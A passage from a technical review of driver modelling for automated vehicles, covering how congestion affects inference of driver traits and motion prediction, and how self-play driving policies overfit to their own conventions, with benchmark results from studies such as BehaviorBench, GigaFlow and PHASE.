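All five models reproduced the observed gaps about equally well, but the desired speeds inferred from them range from 45 to 144 km/h. Any estimate of how fast these people would drive on an open road therefore depends mainly on the choice of model.

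The traits that congestion should reveal were not stable either. The IDM and the ACC variant both include a desired time gap, but the fitted value was 2.05 s for the IDM and 1.25 s for the ACC variant. A time gap estimated with one model may therefore be wrong for another. This doesn't contradict Treiber and Kesting, who kept the model the same and fitted one driver at a time.

Hou and colleagues also watched videos of the sequences in which all the models went wrong. Early in a jam, one driver stopped 3.5 m behind the car ahead, but by the end stopped just over 0.5 m behind it. The IDM has a single minimum distance for each driver, so it cannot reproduce this. Some drivers coasted with their feet off both pedals. Others let the engine pull the car slowly forward while the gap ahead grew. One car, a 2007 Honda Accord, reached 1.39 m/s this way before the driver pressed the accelerator. An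 observer might mistake the large gap for timidity, when the driver just didn't want to keep working the pedals.

Another driver moved into a lane with a short gap and kept the same speed, where the models would have slowed down. The car ahead soon braked, and the driver had to brake hard. Some of the large errors also occurred when drivers were distracted, for example by a phone. A few minutes in a jam may therefore reveal a lot about a driver's attention and comfort, but less about any lasting preference.

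Hou and colleagues excluded three sequences in which drivers seemed to be anticipating a merge from the next lane, because the models had no information about neighbouring lanes. This was reasonable for a study of car-following, but an automated vehicle that is about to change lanes in dense traffic needs to know how drivers respond to someone who wants to merge.

They also tried parameters that earlier studies had estimated mostly from faster traffic. These consistently failed to reproduce the drivers' motion in congestion. Part of the failure may be due to differences in the drivers and roads. Still, it suggests that parameters estimated for a driver on the open highway may not be reliable when that driver is in a jam.

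### Prediction errors in dense traffic

A vehicle can predict a neighbour's motion without knowing the driver's traits, so denser traffic could make traits harder to infer but motion easier to predict. *Towards Incorporating Contextual Knowledge into the Prediction of Driving Behavior* (Wirthmüller, Schlechtriemen and colleagues, 2020) found something like this for sideways motion. The study used highD, a set of drone recordings from six sections of German highway that covers about 45,000 km of driving, and made predictions only for passenger cars. It defined density as the number of vehicles per kilometre per lane.

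The system first estimates whether a car will change lanes to the left, change to the right or keep its lane over the next five seconds. Three statistical models, one for each possibility, then predict the car's sideways position from its sideways speed and its distance from the centre of the lane. The final prediction is a weighted average of the three models' predictions. The median error five seconds ahead was just under 0.18 m.

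As density rose, the error fell for cars that kept their lane but rose or stayed about the same for cars that changed lanes. Wirthmüller and colleagues suggest that drivers who keep their lane sway less from side to side when traffic is slow. Lane changes take longer in dense traffic but reach a higher sideways speed. A driver may drift towards the lane marking for some time to show that they intend to change lanes, then move over abruptly when a suitable gap appears. The intention is visible early, but the timing of the lane change depends on when the gap appears and whether the driver accepts it.

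Some of the increase may be due to the predictor rather than the traffic. The models that predicted sideways position had no information about density, so they could not account for lane changes being slower to start and more abrupt in dense traffic. Wirthmüller and colleagues argue that future systems should include this information.

The same applies to other conditions that affect everyone on the road. Two driving-simulator studies found that people keep larger distances in fog. A vehicle that did not allow for the weather could misclassify the drivers around it as timid.

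Density may affect prediction mostly through speed. In *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared how a road user's own motion, the surrounding road users and other features of the scene influenced predictions at intersections. The road user's own motion had a relatively strong effect on both the prediction error and the model's uncertainty. If highways are similar, a slow car might be easy to predict because it is slow, whether or not the road is crowded. Comparing cars at the same speed in light and dense traffic could test this.

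The improvement may not extend to predicting motion along the road. In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' tests, assuming that each car would keep a constant speed worked much less well in the slower traffic of US Highway 101 than on German highways. The roads differed in more than density, but congestion is a plausible explanation because cars in stop-and-go traffic keep changing speed. Dense traffic may therefore make it easier to predict which lane a car will be in, but harder to predict how far along the lane it will be.

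Uncertainty about a driver's traits matters most when a gap opens. When the lanes are full, MOBIL's safety condition prevents everyone from changing lanes, so considerate and selfish drivers crawl along in the same way. Suppose a gap then opens in the next lane, and moving into it would force the car behind to brake at 2.5 m/s². Of Sunberg and Kochenderfer's three types, only the aggressive driver, whose safe braking limit is 3 m/s², would consider taking it. That limit had no effect on how the driver behaved while crawling. Unless traits are correlated strongly enough for following distance to be a good clue, the ego vehicle can't predict whether the driver will take the gap, even though its predictions were accurate until then.

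### iPLAN at double density

Wu and colleagues ran one experiment in denser traffic, in response to a reviewer. They kept the chaotic mix, doubled the density, trained iPLAN and MAPPO once each for 1 million steps, and tested each method in 32 episodes. The table compares the results with their single runs at normal density, which lasted 1.2 million training steps.

| | iPLAN, normal density | iPLAN, double density | MAPPO, normal density | MAPPO, double density |
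|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 64.4% | 50.6% | 26.9% | 18.1% |
| Steps survived | 74.9 | 56.2 | 44.6 | 35.8 |
| Speed (m/s) | 22.0 | 19.8 | 29.9 | 24.0 |

At double density, 81 of iPLAN's 160 vehicles avoided a crash, compared with 29 of MAPPO's. The gap is far too large to be due to chance in the test episodes, but each method was trained only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

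The effect of density itself is less certain. iPLAN's success rate was 13.8 percentage points lower than at normal density, with a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 26.8 points, calculated from the published intervals. The shorter training probably contributed little to the drop, because iPLAN's reward in the repeat tests hardly changed between 1 million and 1.45 million steps.

The traffic was denser, but probably not jammed. The iPLAN learners averaged 19.8 m/s (71 km/h), well above Hou and colleagues' limit of 40 km/h. The density may also have fallen during the episodes as aggressive drivers pulled away. The test therefore provides little evidence about slow traffic, where desired speed can no longer be inferred.

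Inference might be harder at double density because slower cars hold up more of the aggressive drivers. Their speed then no longer distinguishes them, and iPLAN's style encoder lacks the gap information that would. A learner also observes at most 15 vehicles. Over eight lanes and 200 m of road, that is only about 10 vehicles per kilometre of lane, counting the learner, so in dense traffic it may miss some of the cars around it. However, neighbours who all drive at similar speeds stay in view longer, which gives the slow style estimate more time to settle.

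Less room to manoeuvre would also cause more crashes, even for a learner that knew every neighbour's parameters. A learner travelling at 20 m/s that finds a stopped car 40 m ahead has two seconds to react, enough for two decisions at Highway-Env's default rate. If the car is 20 m ahead, the learner has time for only one decision. Dense traffic also leaves fewer spaces to move into, and one driver's mistake affects others sooner.

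The success rate combines these effects, and the test does not separate them. At double density, Wu and colleagues did not run IPPO or the versions of iPLAN with only one module, so it is unclear whether either kind of inference helped. iPLAN led MAPPO by 32.5 points there, compared with 37.5 at normal density. The smaller lead does not suggest that inference becomes more valuable in denser traffic, although MAPPO's success rate was already so low at normal density that it had less room to fall.

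Testing a fully informed learner at both densities would help separate the two explanations. If its success rate also fell by about 14 points, lack of room could account for all of iPLAN's decline. If it hardly fell, harder inference would be the more likely cause. Also running the mild mix at double density would show whether the mix of drivers matters more when the road is crowded.

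## Drivers the learner has not met

In Wu and colleagues' highway experiments, the learners met the same three types of scripted driver in testing as in training. The tests therefore show how the learners cope with varied drivers, but not with unfamiliar ones. Even traffic in which everyone drives alike can be completely new to a learner, and a learner trained among many styles may handle all of them and still fail when it meets a new one.

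Let $P_{\text{train}}(\theta)$ and $P_{\text{test}}(\theta)$ be the distributions of driver parameters in training and in testing. Unfamiliarity is the share of $P_{\text{test}}$ that lies where $P_{\text{train}}$ is close to zero. Sunberg and Kochenderfer advise assuming a wide range of drivers, which can help keep that share small.

### Conventions that only copies share

In self-play, copies of one policy control all the vehicles, so the learner never encounters another policy during training. The other vehicles improve as it does, and researchers don't need to write driver models or collect recordings. But the copies may settle on conventions that work only among themselves.

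Suppose two cars reach a junction together, one on a main road and one on a side road. The side-road car gains nothing by waiting, but if it goes, it gains 1 when the other car yields and loses 10 when they crash. Going is the better choice if main-road cars yield more than 10 times in 11. Side-road cars then learn to go, which gives main-road cars even more reason to yield. If main-road cars seldom yield, side-road cars learn to wait and main-road cars learn to go. Both habits prevent crashes, and the reward doesn't favour the one people use.

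*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes a habit of this kind in a policy trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The researchers staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line on a side road. A person on the main road would expect to go first, but the main-road car yielded in 59% of the encounters. There were no collisions. Hiding the stop lines from the cars changed the outcome of only one encounter, so the cars were evidently using some other cue.

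The policy also relied on other drivers to cooperate. In tests among scripted cars, it sometimes pulled out to overtake while another car was approaching. Both cars braked in time, and then neither moved out of the way.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, describe such conventions as effective but "alien". Their self-play policy earned a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road. It drove very fast and passed through narrow gaps, partly because discounting makes an early reward worth more than a late one. Its episodes lasted 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for a version trained to stay close to human driving.

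Training against a fixed population can cause a similar problem. Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies only among replayed human drivers. The policies caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of tests with replayed drivers, and in 0.8–1.2% of tests where copies of the policy drove all the cars.

### A benchmark with eight kinds of traffic

In BehaviorBench, which *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* introduced in May 2026, a planner controls one car and the drivers around it vary. There are eight kinds of traffic. Four are IDM drivers, a self-play policy, replayed human drivers and SMART, a model that imitates recorded drivers. Three more come from a single network that can drive aggressively, normally or cautiously, and the last mixes those three styles.

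The harder of its two test sets contains 1,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded urban traffic. The researchers ranked scenes by how much interaction they involved, with the most weight on crossing paths and near-collisions. They halved a scene's rating if the car could reach its goal without turning or changing lanes. Each scene then earns a score of

$$100\,(1-C)(1-O)\,G\,\big(0.2\,S_{\text{comfort}}+0.5\,S_{\text{alignment}}+0.3\,S_{\text{centre}}\big).$$

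Here $C$ is 1 if the car caused a collision, $O$ is 1 if it left the road, and $G$ is 1 if it reached its goal. Each is otherwise 0. A car that causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal therefore scores zero. The $S$ terms, between 0 and 1, measure comfort, alignment with the lane and closeness to its centre.

The table shows how a planner trained by ordinary self-play performed. The scores are averages over three training runs, but the other two columns appear to come from a single run.

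| Other drivers | Score | Reached the goal | Caused a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 96.9% | 0.5% |
| SMART | 47.2 | 81.5% | 4.6% |
| Aggressive | 46.5 | 79.3% | 3.6% |
| IDM | 45.1 | 80.2% | 4.0% |
| Normal | 42.6 | 73.7% | 5.0% |
| Mixture of three styles | 42.6 | 73.3% | 5.0% |
| Cautious | 40.1 | 69.6% | 5.1% |
| Replayed human drivers | 37.1 | 63.7% | 21.2% |

Among other self-play cars, the planner nearly always reached its goal and lost points mainly for an uncomfortable ride and poor lane-keeping. Its score fell by 24% among IDM drivers, but unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop. Self-play traffic is easier than IDM traffic for all five planners in the benchmark. Even a planner that follows the IDM scored 20.6 among self-play cars and 15.1 among IDM cars, a drop of 27%. Self-play cars probably get out of the way sooner, because they drive quickly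 to their goals and the simulator removes them when they arrive.

Collisions are better evidence of overfitting. The self-play planner caused eight times as many collisions among IDM drivers as among self-play drivers. The IDM planner's rate barely changed, from 1.5% to 1.7%, though it also reached far fewer goals and so had fewer chances to collide. In tests at intervals over $10^{11}$ training steps, the self-play planner's collision rate in IDM traffic did not steadily improve and stayed about ten times as high as in self-play traffic. The gap was even larger with a more detailed reward that included comfort and lane-keeping.

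Some of the collisions with replayed drivers may have been unavoidable, because those drivers cannot react. But the IDM planner caused collisions in only 3.6% of the same scenes and SMART in 8.7%, which suggests that the self-play planner often depends on others making room. This leads to crashes more often in some set-ups than in others. The BehaviorBench planner caused collisions in 9.5% of randomly chosen Waymo scenes with replayed drivers, compared with 2.1% for Cornelisse and colleagues' self-play policy.

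The self-play planner caused only slightly more collisions in cautious traffic than in aggressive traffic, but it reached its goal much less often. Cautious drivers lose reward for exceeding 10 m/s (36 km/h) or for coming within eight seconds of hitting the car ahead, so they hold everyone up. This slow traffic probably explains much of the difference, since all five planners scored lower among cautious drivers.

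SMART had a more serious problem when used as a planner, causing collisions in 17.9% of scenes with aggressive drivers and 35.7% of scenes with cautious ones. The researchers suggest that its model of interaction is poorly calibrated to drivers who yield. A planner that expects the car ahead to move off may hit it if that car waits instead.

### Whether mixing the styles adds difficulty

The table compares each planner's score in the mixture with its average over the three pure styles.

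| Planner | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious | Average of the three | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 46.5 | 42.6 | 40.1 | 43.1 | 42.6 |
| IDM | 11.2 | 8.0 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 7.8 |
| PDM | 20.8 | 14.0 | 8.4 | 14.4 | 12.7 |
| SMART | 23.7 | 18.8 | 10.0 | 17.5 | 14.9 |
| PDM with self-play | 53.2 | 47.0 | 39.1 | 46.4 | 44.9 |

PDM is a rule-based planner that compares 15 candidate plans and cannot change lanes. The hybrid in the last row uses PDM's plan if it finds an acceptable one and the self-play policy otherwise.

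All five planners did worse in the mixture, but only by 0.4 to 2.6 points. The self-play planner's drop of 0.5 is much smaller than the standard deviation of 2.3 between its training runs. SMART's drop of 2.6 is the largest, roughly twice its standard error if the tests are treated as independent. In the benchmark's other 1,000 scenes, chosen at random, the differences ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.2.

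Even a real difference could have a cause other than the difficulty of inferring styles. One cautious driver can hold up a whole queue, so a lane with a few cautious drivers may move almost as slowly as a lane full of them. Even a planner that knew every driver's style would then score closer to its result in cautious traffic than to the average.

Mixing styles therefore adds little difficulty here, much less than the choice of style does. Mavrogiannis and colleagues, by contrast, found that a learner collided more often in mixed traffic than in uniform traffic. However, their learner had trained among both driver types, whereas none of these planners had trained among the three styles.

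### Varying the reward weights in self-play

The main remedy for overfitting is to make the copies behave differently from one another. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, did this in a simulator called GigaFlow by giving each vehicle its own reward weights. In simplified form, vehicle $i$ receives

$$R_i=\sum_k \alpha_{ik}\,r_{ik},$$

where $r_{ik}$ is one part of the reward, such as reaching a goal or colliding, and $\alpha_{ik}$ is its weight. The simulator draws new weights at the start of each episode. A vehicle with a low weight on red lights may run them, and a few vehicles even drive against the traffic.

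One network drives all the vehicles and receives the reward weights of the vehicle it is controlling as an input. This method, called reward conditioning, lets researchers choose a driving style after training by setting the weights. Each vehicle observes its neighbours' positions, headings, velocities and sizes, but not their weights, goals or accelerations, so it must cope with bold and cautious neighbours without being told which are which.

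Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also added erratic drivers. Up to 5% of vehicles occasionally failed to detect others, and up to 10% braked sharply at random moments. The aim was to produce a defensive driver whose safety does not depend on others' cooperation.

A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The resulting policy beat the best earlier specialist systems on three benchmarks (CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax) without training on any of them. In Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers reviewed these collisions and judged that the policy could have avoided only five. They attributed the rest to the benchmark's other cars or to scenes that began with vehicles already in contact.

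These results are good evidence that the policy can handle some unfamiliar drivers. The other cars in nuPlan and Waymax follow versions of the IDM, although the paper's abstract describes tests "amidst human drivers". Success in nuPlan is weaker evidence than it seems, because *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* reports that simple lane-following with collision checks nearly solves nuPlan's standard test.

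GigaFlow's policy averaged 3 million km between incidents in traffic where it drove all the vehicles, with weights that put safety first. This shows how reliably cautious copies of the policy drive among themselves, but provides no evidence about how it would drive among unfamiliar drivers.

Varying the weights also worked less well at smaller scales. Sisask and colleagues used a similar method and confirmed that it produced different driving styles, but their better model collided in 2.2% of Waymax scenes, compared with 0.43% for GigaFlow. That model had about a tenth as many parameters as GigaFlow and trained on 57 years of driving. Their other model trained on 630 years and collided in 4.3% of scenes, so the amount of experience cannot be the only reason for the gap.

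BehaviorBench's aggressive, normal and cautious drivers come from a network trained with varied weights for $10^{11}$ steps. As a planner among IDM drivers, the normal version caused collisions in 3.7% of the interactive scenes, only slightly better than the ordinary self-play planner's 4.0%. The two planners also had different controls and rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of varied weights. But it gives no sign that they greatly reduce collisions at that number of training steps, which is about a tenth of GigaFlow's.

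Varied weights may also not be enough, because they change how much each driver prioritizes speed or safety, but the drivers may still share arbitrary conventions about who goes first. *SHRED* (2026) notes that GigaFlow's variety comes mainly from such inputs to one shared network. Sisask and colleagues' policy ignored stop lines even though it had trained with varied weights.

Human data can supply the missing conventions. Cornelisse and colleagues trained a small imitation policy $\tau$ on recorded driving and then penalised the self-play policy $\pi$ for departing from it:

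$$L=L_{\text{PPO}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)\big].$$

The first term is the usual training loss, the second measures how far the two policies' action probabilities differ, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Using thirty minutes of human driving cut the rate at which the policy caused collisions among replayed drivers from 2.1% to 0.7%. In the 200 hardest scenes, policies trained this way still caused collisions at a rate of 2.1–2.8%. *SPACeR* (2025) also draws on human behaviour, but it rewards human-like driving using a large model trained on recordings.

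### Varied vehicles on real highway scenes

GigaFlow and BehaviorBench focus on city driving. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues, 2026) presents PHASE, a similar method for highways. Each vehicle has a goal, a target speed of up to 40 m/s, a type (car or articulated truck) and a control range. The control range, between 0.1 and 1, scales the vehicle's commands to speed up or slow down, so a vehicle with a low value responds sluggishly.

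Each vehicle observes the position, speed, heading and dimensions of the 16 nearest vehicles, including any trailer, so it can easily recognise a truck. It cannot observe their target speeds or control ranges. In training, each vehicle's target speed is set at a random offset from its starting speed, so its current speed is often a useful clue to its target. Its control range shows only when it changes speed.

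Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues trained PHASE on artificial traffic on 22 American highway maps, then tested it on 512 ten-second scenes from exiD, a set of German highway recordings. In 96.3% of cases, a vehicle reached its goal without causing a collision with another vehicle. The rate was 26.6% for an earlier self-play method trained on the same artificial traffic, and 43.7% when that method used PHASE's network.

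The tests used new roads and starting positions but probably not new drivers, since PHASE appears to have controlled all the vehicles, with control ranges drawn at random. The 96.3% result therefore shows that the policy can drive among varied copies of itself in unfamiliar places, but not how well it would drive among the people in the recordings.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of varied drivers. Removing any one of three training techniques lowered the success rate to between 83.9% and 91.9%, but the researchers did not report a version in which all vehicles had the same settings. Slower traffic was also denser in training. The slowest traffic began with about 176 vehicles averaging 6.7 m/s, and the fastest with about 16 averaging 31.6 m/s. The success rate therefore reflects practice with different densities as well as different drivers.

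### Recognising styles or being careful with everyone

A policy trained among varied drivers might learn to recognise each neighbour's style and respond to it, or it might learn to leave enough room for almost any driver. Either would reduce collisions, so a low collision rate does not show which one the policy has learned.

The design of the networks settles part of the question. GigaFlow's policy has no memory, and PHASE's includes the last three steps of a vehicle's own acceleration and steering but no history of its neighbours. Neither can build up an estimate of a neighbour over time, as iPLAN does. The best action for such a policy is

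$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_{\theta}P(\theta\mid o)\,Q(o,a,\theta),$$

where $o$ is the current observation, $\theta$ is the neighbour's style and $Q$ is the long-run reward to expect from action $a$ if the neighbour has that style. The policy can respond to a style that is visible at once, such as very high speed. Otherwise it has to choose what works best on average across all the drivers who would look the same at that moment. Since a crash costs far more than a short delay, that usually means leaving room.

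A policy with memory could replace $o$ with the whole history of observations, which would make $P(\theta\mid o)$ more precise the longer it observed a driver. BehaviorBench's networks and one of Sisask and colleagues' models have memory. The ordinary self-play planner had little incentive in training to use memory this way, because it met only copies of itself. The network trained with varied weights had more incentive, but the researchers did not test whether it recognised its neighbours' styles.

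Sisask and colleagues' collision records hint that careful drivers did not recognise careless ones and keep away from them. Drivers with a collision weight below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of random pairs would include one. When one driver was careless, the other's carefulness made little difference unless both had very low weights. It should have mattered more if careful drivers were recognising and avoiding careless ones. The data come from the model without memory, whose drivers could not have watched a neighbour over time. But even a driver who knows that a neighbour is careless may have no room to move away.

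A direct test of whether a policy recognises driving styles would show it the same scene after two different histories. In one, the car alongside has just made room for another driver, and in the other it has just cut one off. A policy that recognises styles should be more likely to merge in front of the first car, while one that is equally careful with everyone should act the same in both cases. GigaFlow's policy would have to act the same because it receives identical inputs.

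Researchers could also train a version that is given its neighbours' true reward weights. If it drove no better than one without them, general caution would be enough. If it drove much better, they could test whether a policy with memory closes part of the gap, and whether that policy loses its advantage when they erase its memory halfway through an episode.

Both kinds of policy would then need testing among drivers whose styles fall outside the training range. A policy that recognises styles may treat an unfamiliar driver as the most similar type from training and merge with too little caution. A policy that leaves room for everyone might be safer with these drivers, though slower among considerate ones.
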